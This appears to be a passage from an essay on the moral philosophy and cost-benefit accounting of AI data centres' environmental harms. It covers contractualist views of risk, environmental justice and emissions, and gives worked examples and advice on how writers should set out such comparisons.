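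Norcross's practical argument is harder to dismiss. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many lives in the United States, but most people think the country has no duty to impose one. They accept deaths in return for convenience. *Headaches* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes the same point about coal miners, some of whom die so that other people can have electricity.

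Miners choose their job and are paid for it, and drivers benefit from the roads that endanger them. Norcross replies that higher speed limits also kill some people who never go near a car, because faster driving burns more petrol and adds particles to the air. Anyone who accepts those deaths needs to explain why a data centre is different. But a reader could as easily conclude that people are wrong to tolerate those deaths, and that those who breathe the fumes are owed more than they get.

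Arguments by small steps can also count against building data centres. Norcross discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle about a man wired to a machine that delivers electric current. The man receives $10,000 each time he turns it up by one setting, and he can't feel the difference, so he keeps turning it up. At setting 1,000 he is in agony and would give back all the money to return to zero. Each new data centre may likewise add too few particles for an air monitor to register. Norcross answers that some of the steps must do real harm even if the man can't notice it, and the same is true of particles. A regulator should therefore judge the whole planned series of sites as well as the next one.

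### Judging a risk before or after the event

Each of the million neighbours has only a very small chance of being one of the five who die, though the discussion so far has treated the victims as certain to die. Contractualists disagree about whether a person's complaint should be about the chance or the death.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues that the chance of harm is what matters, a view called ex ante ("before the event") contractualism. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains it with Frick's example of a million children who will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die.

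Frick recommends the riskier vaccine because it is better for each child. If life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, the safe vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the risky one 9.99. Whatever happens, officials can tell every family that they did what was best for their child. Ex post ("after the event") contractualism compares the outcomes instead. Someone will almost certainly die from the risky vaccine, and death is worse than a paralysed leg, so on this view officials should choose the safe one.

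Frick's argument is strongest when the people who bear the risk also benefit, as the children do. The data centre's neighbours in the example get nothing. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) shows that the ex ante view can still approve such a case, by comparing each person's small risk with each beneficiary's certain loss if the activity stops. For the data centre, that means comparing the value of one neighbour's risk with one user's loss of $100.

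| People who share the risk | Each one's risk of dying in a year | Value of that risk at $10 million a death | Ex ante verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 | $50 | Permitted |
| 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $100 | Balanced |
| 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | Forbidden |
| 5 | Certain | No sum would be enough | Forbidden |

Five people die in every row. The ex post verdict is also the same in every row, because somebody will almost certainly be killed and their death is a greater burden than losing $100. With a million people at risk, the chance of at least one death in a year is over 99%.

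The choice between the two views determines whether the data centre is allowed, because the victims of its pollution are never identified. When planners know who will die, both views forbid it. But turbine exhaust exposes everyone to a small risk, and no one ever learns which people it killed. Someone who judges prospects in advance will therefore approve the site, while someone who judges outcomes will reject it, and no later evidence will settle their disagreement.

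The ex ante view has uncomfortable results. A company could move from the third row to the first by building a taller chimney, which would spread the same smoke over more people without preventing any deaths. The verdict also depends on how finely the regulator divides up the population. If 10,000 elderly people with heart disease account for four of the five deaths, each of them runs a risk of 1 in 2,500. At $10 million a death, that risk is worth $4,000 a year, and the data centre is forbidden. On this view, a company that avoided finding out who was vulnerable would have a stronger moral case than one that did the research.

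Rüger presses this objection with a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at the one box of ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or at the 25 boxes of reinforced glass, leaving those hostages with minor permanent injuries. If you can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the ordinary box, both kinds of contractualist would spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary box, and each has slightly better prospects if the villain shoots at it. The ex ante view would then let him kill whoever is inside. Rüger can't see why making the glass opaque should make a difference.

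The ex post view has the opposite fault. Endörfer discusses air travel, where falling debris will eventually injure someone on the ground who has never flown. If that person's injury outweighs anything a passenger gains, flying is wrong, and so are many ordinary activities. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the resulting dilemma, in which contractualism makes most public policy hard to justify if policies are judged by their outcomes, but becomes hard to tell apart from cost-benefit analysis if they are judged by their prospects.

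Endörfer narrows the ex post rule to foreseeable harms, meaning those that at least one person is more or less certain to suffer. A data centre that reduced its expected deaths to one every twenty years would pass this test in any single year. But a hundred such sites would be expected to cause five deaths a year, so the result depends on whether a regulator considers one permit or the whole industry.

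### Paying for the risk or paying for the harm

Compensation can bring the two views closer together. Endörfer imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to falling debris. If everyone under the flight paths runs a one-in-a-million risk, airlines could pay each of them $0.50 in advance, or pay $500,000 to each person who is hurt. The expected cost is the same, and the two schemes are equally good for Jeb when judged in advance, so an ex ante contractualist has no reason to insist on the second. Endörfer calls it callous to tell Jeb after the accident that he has already been paid his fifty cents.

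Some ex ante contractualists say that people would still have a general duty to help Jeb. Endörfer answers that if this duty is as generous as full compensation, ex post contractualists could permit flying too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage. If the duty is less generous, Jeb is left much worse off than he needed to be.

In the data centre case, $50 million could provide $50 a year for each of a million neighbours or $10 million for each of the five families. Endörfer's argument supports paying the families, but nobody can tell them apart from the other 9,000 or so that are bereaved in a normal year. Dividing the money among all of them would give each about $5,600, so the five would get far too little and most of the money would go to families whose loss the data centre did not cause.

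Full compensation is supposed to leave the victim no worse off, and no payment can do that for someone who has died. An ex post contractualist could accept payment for asthma or noise, but would probably want deaths prevented. Both kinds of contractualist would also require the filters. Endörfer cites the philosopher Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk, and the filters cost each user only $20 of the $100. A company that could have fitted filters but didn't would be in the wrong under nearly every theory here.

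### Fair shares, respect and a say

Environmental justice starts with who already bears the most environmental harm. In Houston in the late 1970s, the sociologist Robert Bullard found that all five city-owned landfills and six of the city's eight incinerators were in mostly Black neighbourhoods, although Black people made up only about a quarter of the population. Each site might have passed a cost-benefit test, but the objection is to the overall pattern, so a regulator has to consider a neighbourhood's existing burdens before judging a new facility there.

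*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) finds a similar pattern across the AI industry, in which marginalised communities bear a disproportionate share of the harm and a few well-resourced actors get the benefits. The finding is based on a literature review and six interviews, so it is a general judgement and not a measurement of who lives near data centres. The neighbourhoods around Vantage are a counterexample, since they are richer than the state average.

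The political theorist David Schlosberg argues that justice requires recognition and participation as well as fair distribution. Recognition means that officials treat people as equals whose way of life matters, and participation means that people have a part in the decision. An official who approves turbines in a district because it is "already industrial" fails to recognise the people who live there, even if the turbines cause no deaths.

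The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to impose an unequal risk, and borrows the standard of consent from medicine. Her standard requires that people know about the risk, understand it, are competent to decide and are free to refuse. The secrecy agreements that some data-centre developers use violate the first condition. It is harder to judge whether a town was free to refuse if it accepted $50 million because it had no other way to repair its schools.

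Requiring everyone's consent creates a holdout problem. Suppose all million neighbours must sign, and 999,999 have signed for $50 each. The last one can demand almost all of the remaining $50 million. If many people try this, the deal collapses, and the filters, the payments and the users' gains are lost. A single person who opposes AI on principle could also block the project.

Contractualists avoid the problem by asking what people could reasonably reject, instead of what they do reject. A neighbour who demands $50 million to accept a risk worth $50 is being unreasonable, but one with a weak heart who lives at the fence may have a reasonable objection. Someone else must then decide which objections are reasonable, and that person may be the official who wants the tax revenue.

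Communities usually settle such questions by voting, which lets a majority with little at stake overrule the people who live closest to the pollution. A county could combine a vote with a legal limit on the risk to any one person, so that voters could decide about noise, taxes and land but could not approve a greater risk to a neighbour's life. Environmental justice would then permit the data centre if the neighbourhood was not already overburdened, residents had the facts early enough to change the plan, and those most at risk had protection that did not depend on the vote.

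Researchers know little about which terms residents would think fair. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies, 768 of them on well-being. Only about 1% of those 768 looked at harm from the computing itself, such as a site's effect on its neighbours, and few used methods that involve the people affected.

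### Luxury and subsistence emissions

Most people harmed by carbon emissions can't vote on a site or sign an agreement, because they live elsewhere or are not yet born. The philosopher Henry Shue proposed in 1993 that the purpose of an emission should matter. Subsistence emissions are those people must produce to live a minimally decent life, such as those from growing food. Luxury emissions serve wants that people could give up without serious loss. Shue argued that it is unfair to ask poor people to cut subsistence emissions so that rich people can keep their luxury emissions.

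On this view, the weight of the users' $100 depends on what it consists of. If it is medical advice for people with no doctor, there is a strong case for allowing the emissions behind it. If it is entertainment, those emissions should be among the first cut when the world has to reduce them. Some cases are easy to sort, since generating a single short video can use as much energy as a language model's checks for more than 130 patients at Penda Health.

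Most uses of AI lie between subsistence and luxury, and the same use can fall on either side. The nurse in Oregon could write the discharge letter without help, while a patient in a village with no clinic may have nobody else to ask. A use can also serve an essential purpose wastefully. If a small model would answer the patient equally well, only the emissions from the small model count as subsistence emissions, and any additional emissions from a larger model are luxury emissions.

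Training emissions are the hardest to classify because the same model serves the patient and the video-maker. Dividing these emissions in proportion to the computing each group uses would assign most of them to heavy users, who are more often in rich countries. Companies can answer that luxury users pay for the model that the patient uses free. That is a fair point if the company offers the service to people who can't pay and a cheaper model would not serve them equally well.

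A government could apply Shue's distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions without inspecting anyone's prompts. It could charge for carbon and return the money to poor households, or require data centres to delay video generation before they delay hospital work when the grid is short of power. The distinction would still permit luxury uses of AI as long as total emissions stayed within a limit that left room for everyone's subsistence. Total emissions are now well above any such limit, so the distinction would count against new data centres that run on fossil fuels and mainly serve entertainment.

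### Proportionality

Philosophers who write about AI's environmental costs have mostly asked whether a particular use is proportionate, without settling how to add up gains and harms across people. In 2021, Aimee van Wynsberghe, a philosopher at the University of Bonn, distinguished between using AI for sustainability and making AI itself sustainable. She called for a way to judge whether the carbon footprint of training a model is proportionate to the model's task. With Scott Robbins, she later argued that AI is becoming infrastructure that societies will find hard to abandon, which is a reason to judge proportionality before building it. The invented example leaves out this difficulty because it treats each year as a fresh choice.

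UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021, goes further and states that AI should not be used where its negative effects on the environment are disproportionate. It also calls for evidence that an application will have its intended effect, and for precaution where that evidence is lacking. The text is not binding and does not define "disproportionate". A utilitarian could read it as a ban on projects whose costs exceed their benefits, which would allow the example because its net benefit is $50 million, while a contractualist could read it as a ban on causing deaths for the sake of small conveniences, which would rule the example out.

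Schön and colleagues want regulators to apply a proportionality test before a company releases a model, deploys it widely or makes a major addition to its infrastructure. The test would weigh social benefits against environmental and justice costs. To be workable, it would need rules on whether small gains may be added together, whether the neighbours' risk is judged before or after the event, and who must be compensated.

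Some thinkers would also count harm to nature that affects no human. *Rethinking AI in the age of climate collapse* (Vega, 2026), a short essay by a computing researcher, cites deep ecology, which holds that all living things have value in themselves. On that view, a dried-up wetland is a loss even if nobody downstream goes short of water. The essay gives a regulator a reason to count that loss but no way to weigh it against the users' $100 or the five deaths.

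## How a writer should set out the comparison

Two writers can use the same measurements and reach opposite conclusions about AI because they made different choices without telling the reader. A writer can avoid this by making the choices in a set order and stating each one.

### Settle what the comparison is about

A writer should first say which decision the piece is judging, such as whether to send a prompt, permit a site or pay for the next increase in computing. In KQED's *Does AI Have to Be Bad News for the Planet?*, the economist Meghan Busse suggests that whether each chatbot query hurts the planet may be the wrong question, and asks instead whether demand for AI is locking in decades of fossil fuel use or speeding up investment in clean energy. That is a good question for a government, but it doesn't help a nurse decide whether to use a chatbot for a discharge letter.

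The writer should next state what would happen without the data centre. *AI data centres face growing backlash* (Sandle, 2026) reports industry leaders' argument that well-planned data centres can revitalise vacant properties. If another buyer would have taken over an empty factory two years later, the data centre only brings its revival forward by two years. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that recent standards for claims about avoided emissions already require a counterfactual and an allowance for rebound effects. A writer can apply the same requirements to claims about jobs or time saved. The writer also has to measure gains and harms against the same alternative. If a rejected data centre would go to the next county, its users would still get the service.

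The writer should then match each benefit to the model and the computing that produce it. Better results from breast-screening software don't count in favour of a new gigawatt data centre. If hospitals use 2% of a frontier model's computing, the writer should weigh the benefits of that use against 2% of the model's environmental impact.

### Use one period, one scale and a range

A writer should measure gains and harms over the same length of time. *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026) estimates that 200 to 1,000 chatbot prompts would raise an average person's emissions and water use by 1%, but doesn't state the period. At 0.42 Wh each, 1,000 prompts use 0.42 kWh, which is 1.4% of an American household's electricity for a day and 0.004% for a year. The estimate is therefore plausible only for a day's footprint.

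Whether a water figure measures withdrawal or consumption matters as much as its date. The journalist Hao (2025) wrote in the book *Empire of AI* that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027. The estimate was for withdrawals, and Hao later corrected the word to "use".

A range is more honest than a single figure, and a writer can often find one by tracing a figure to its source. The claim that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes comes from a 2019 study. Luccioni and colleagues explain that the figure, 284 tonnes, was for an automated search through many possible designs. The 2019 study also reported training runs that emitted as little as 12 kilograms. Meta later reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 models, 40 times the "five cars" figure. The "five cars" figure is too high for most models and too low for the largest.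 In a sample of 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use, 75 repeated estimates without mentioning uncertainty or citing a source.

### Put people before totals

A writer should show who gains and who loses before giving any total, because a total can't show whether the people who gain are also the ones who lose. The writer should also list the harms and benefits that have no price beside the ones that do, or readers will count anything left out as zero.

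Finally, the writer should state the moral rule behind the verdict. One sentence is enough, such as "This article adds up gains and losses, whoever receives them" or "This article assumes that small conveniences cannot justify a foreseeable death". Most published comparisons use the first rule without stating it.

### A data centre drawing 100 megawatts

Suppose a state has to decide whether to permit a data centre that would draw 100 megawatts on average, which comes to 876,000 MWh a year. Muller puts the damage from generating electricity for American data centres at $101 per MWh, counting carbon emissions and early deaths from air pollution, so this site would cause about $88 million of damage a year.

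| Who | What they gain or lose | Price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Users, who may live anywhere | Time, advice, entertainment | Unknown, though a survey could estimate it |
| Owners | Profit after paying for chips, power and staff | In the company's accounts |
| The county | Taxes minus tax breaks, and a few permanent jobs | In public budgets |
| People all over the world, now and later | Climate damage | About $72 million lost |
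| People downwind of the power plants | Early deaths | About $16 million lost |
| Neighbours of the site | Noise, land, pressure on water, perhaps higher bills | Mostly none |

Most of the harm that has been priced is therefore spread widely, and little of the concentrated harm has been priced. Writers often miss this distinction. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI Is Being Built as the Inevitable Future*, contrasts a global AI economy with environmental costs that "are local". Palat, in *You made AI photos, from Ghibli to the 80s*, says emissions from fossil-fuel power both warm the planet and settle over communities beside the data centres. Carbon dioxide doesn't settle over any one place, and the power plants that produce the smoke may be far from the data centre. It would be wrong to report the $88 million as the neighbours' loss, or to leave the neighbours out because their losses haven't been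 priced.

The range for this site is about $35 million to $110 million. The low figure uses a carbon price of $50 a tonne instead of $190, and the high figure uses a higher estimate of how deadly particles are. The $33 billion at the top of Muller's national range doesn't apply here, because it comes from assuming that data centres use more electricity, which this example has already fixed.

Ten million users would each have to gain more than $8.80 a year for the total to exceed $88 million. The total would be about the same if 100,000 office workers each saved 20 minutes a week and their time was worth $50 an hour. These gains must remain after paying for the chips, staff and power.

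Suppose the gain after those costs is $150 million a year. The verdict then depends on where the site is and what powers it.

| Version of the project | Priced damage | Gain minus damage |
|---|---|---|
| Average American data centre | $88 million | +$62 million |
| Oregon, at $66 per MWh | $58 million | +$92 million |
| Virginia, at $92 per MWh | $81 million | +$69 million |
| Iowa, at $152 per MWh | $133 million | +$17 million |
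| The extra demand keeps a coal plant open | At least $166 million, from carbon alone | −$16 million or worse |
| New clean power that nobody would otherwise have built | Close to zero | Up to +$150 million, less any extra cost of the power |

Clean power improves the total more than anything else here, but it does little for the neighbours, who still have the noise and the loss of land. Moving the site from Iowa to Oregon cuts air pollution damage from about $36 million to $7 million, but it also exposes a different set of neighbours to the noise.

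Paying each of the 500 nearest households $10,000 a year would cost the company $5 million a year and leave the total unchanged, because the households gain what the company loses. The payments could still change a verdict about fairness if the households had a real choice and the money covered what they lost. Promises of community benefits count only if a contract makes the company keep them. A $72 million carbon charge would help the victims of climate damage only if a government spent it on cutting emissions or protecting people from warming.

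A writer can also calculate how large the unpriced harm would have to be to make the total negative. In the average case, those 500 households would each have to lose $124,000 a year. That is unlikely, so the total probably stays positive, but a positive total doesn't show that the neighbours are treated fairly.

### One text prompt

For a single prompt, the decision is whether one person should send it or do the task without AI. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a short prompt to GPT-4o uses about 0.42 Wh. At $101 of damage per MWh, that comes to about four thousandths of a cent. Someone who earns $30 an hour makes up for that by saving five thousandths of a second.

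Estimates for other prompts vary widely. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists figures from 0.04 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, to 20.9 Wh for DeepSeek-R1, which works through long chains of reasoning. Jegham and colleagues estimate that a long prompt to the most energy-intensive models uses over 33 Wh. Even 33 Wh causes only a third of a cent of damage, which is worth 0.4 seconds of the same person's time, so a wrong answer could easily do more harm than the electricity.

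The short-prompt figure is a poor basis for estimating total electricity use. Jegham and colleagues also estimate that 700 million queries a day would use as much electricity as 35,000 American homes. That is about 1.5 Wh per query, more than three times their figure for a short prompt, so the total presumably includes longer prompts.

If the 100-megawatt data centre only answered short prompts, it could handle 5.7 billion a day, more than twice ChatGPT's estimated 2.5 billion. Short text prompts therefore can't explain the construction of many such sites, which must depend on training, video, agents and other computing. Deciding whether a short prompt justifies its environmental impact thus tells us very little about whether the site does.

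### Faults on both sides

Defenders sometimes use tiny per-prompt figures to dismiss questions about whole industries. Masley's *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment* is right that boycotting chatbots would do almost nothing for the climate. But the post calls its numbers "completely clear and final" and promises an answer to every environmental objection to using ChatGPT. One such objection is that each user supports an industry that is building gas plants, and defenders can't answer it by citing the energy a prompt uses.

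A national comparison can hide a local problem in the same way. The heads of an industry group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, wrote that data centres use less water than "America's golf courses". WIRED (2025) reports that there are 16,000 of these courses, each of which may use 100,000 to 2 million gallons a day. The Google data centre that uses the most water, in Iowa, used about 2.7 million gallons a day in 2024. The group's claim can be true nationally even though this one data centre uses more than any single course.

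Critics make the reverse mistake when they use national totals to discourage individual prompts. In *How bad is AI for the environment?*, Harrington advises readers to think twice before using a generative tool. Sending ten fewer text prompts a day would save about 1.5 kWh a year, about as much as an average American household uses in an hour and a quarter.

Harrington's article also gives a startling total without the figures needed for a comparison. It reports that utilities have postponed retiring 15 fossil-fuel plants that together emit more climate pollution than Massachusetts. But the plants also supply homes and factories, and the article doesn't estimate how much of their output data centres need or what the computing is worth.

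The comparison in UNRIC's press release is misleading in a different way. According to its opening line, by 2030 "AI's water use will match the needs of 1.3 billion people". The total, 9.3 trillion litres, is the water used to generate electricity for all data centres, and Aczel and colleagues expect AI to account for about 40% of it. The "needs" are a minimum of 20 litres a day for each person in sub-Saharan Africa. The same water would supply about 22 million American households, or some 56 million people, at their usual rate of use. Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, so a writer should state how much water each person gets in the one they choose. Turnbull-McRae (2026), in *UN report warns AI could soon use 3% of world's electricity*, also wrongly describes the water as used "for cooling".

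Another fault is to compare the benefits of all AI with the environmental impact of one model. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), a paper by Google, opens by calling AI's transformative power "undeniable", but it measures the median text prompt in one app, at 0.24 Wh, and leaves out training, images and video. Muller's comparison has a related weakness, because it sets a rise in GDP that may be years away against the damage from 2025's electricity. If AI raises output by 1% in 2030, a fair comparison would use the damage done in 2030, when AI will probably use far more power.

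Defenders can also compare present harms with future benefits. Nordhaus (2026), in *Could AI Save the Planet?*, argues that data centres may help to clean up the grid, because fast-growing demand has sped up clean power before. That would count in AI's favour only if data centres led to clean power that nobody would otherwise have built, and if its benefits outweighed the harm from the gas plants built to serve the data centres.

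Nordhaus at least writes "may". The UN release uses "will" about 2030, though its next sentence says "projected". On the other side, Masley also presented a projection as fact. Hao's book had compared the water use of a proposed Google data centre in Cerrillos, Chile, with that of the town's 88,000 residents, and was wrong by a factor of 1,000 because a government document had confused litres with cubic metres. Masley's *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* caught the error but said the site was "actually using" 0.22 times as much water as the town, although Google had never built it.

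Hao corrected the sentence to say that the site "could use" slightly more water than the residents, based on the maximum in Google's application. Masley seems to assume that the site would use about a fifth of that maximum. Hao objects that there is no agreed discount to apply to the maximum, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain when it sought a 48% increase for three data centres. A fair account would say that the site might have used between about a fifth of the residents' consumption and slightly more than all of it, in a region that has had nearly 15 years of drought.

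Writers on both sides treat large groups as if they had one opinion. Ringquist (2026), in *To Change Data Centers, Flip the Narrative on Sustainability*, describes a "nationwide community backlash" and cites a poll in which three in five Americans oppose a data centre near them. But a quarter of respondents took neither side. Nordhaus writes that "the environmental movement has jumped on the bandwagon", but Quentin Good, who co-wrote an environmental group's report on data centres, told Harrington that the centres' water use is not a crisis in Virginia. It is more accurate to name the people concerned, such as families who live next to a data centre, electricians who want the work or a council that needs the taxes.

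### One paragraph rewritten

Bove (2026), in *Data centers are dealing hidden damage to environmental and public health*, reports Muller's estimate of $25 billion in damage. The article opens by saying that data centres have a hidden cost that "dwarfs their price tag", and identifies it as "the health of Americans living near them". It also reports that investment in North American data centres surged by $47 billion last year, nearly twice the supposedly larger cost. A later paragraph mentions that greenhouse gases will harm future generations, but the article then refers to "the $25 billion in health costs". A fairer opening might read:

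The economist Nicholas Muller estimates that generating electricity for American data centres caused about $25 billion of damage in 2025, with a range of $10–33 billion. About $20 billion of this is climate damage, which will affect people all over the world for generations. The rest is early deaths from air pollution, mostly in big cities and often far from any data centre. The estimate leaves out noise, water use and higher electricity bills, which can seriously affect people living near a site. AI accounts for roughly $3.7 billion of the total. If AI raised American output by 0.5%, the gain would be about 40 times AI's share of the damage, but national statistics do not yet show such a rise.

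This version is less dramatic, but neighbours can see from it which of their losses the estimate covers. It also includes the industry's best argument and the main reason to doubt it.

### When to give a verdict

A writer should give a verdict when it holds across the whole range of plausible figures and under most of the moral rules that readers accept. For example, a text prompt does a fraction of a cent of damage even at the highest estimate, so presenting it as a close question would mislead readers. A writer should also say that a site ought to install cheap filters if they would prevent most of its pollution deaths, because nearly every moral theory would require it.

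The 100-megawatt site does not pass this test. Its total is positive on an average grid and negative if it keeps a coal plant open. Even a positive total won't persuade someone who thinks saved minutes can't justify a death. The writer should therefore give only conditions, not an overall verdict, and make them specific enough to check. For instance, the benefits exceed the priced harm if users gain more than $88 million a year beyond the cost of the service and the utility does not delay closing a coal plant to supply the site. The arrangement is fair to the neighbours only if the permit limits noise and the company pays for any new power lines.

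Writers can also use conditional statements to avoid finding out the facts. A reporter shouldn't write "it depends on the power source" when the permit lists gas turbines. The reporter should look up the permit, ask the utility which plants it will keep open, and say so if the utility refuses to answer.

Whether a writer should reach a verdict also depends on the writer's job. A news reporter can give the result under two moral rules and let readers choose between them. An editorial writer or a county official has to choose even when the evidence is incomplete, and should say which uncertain fact the choice depends on and what evidence would change it.
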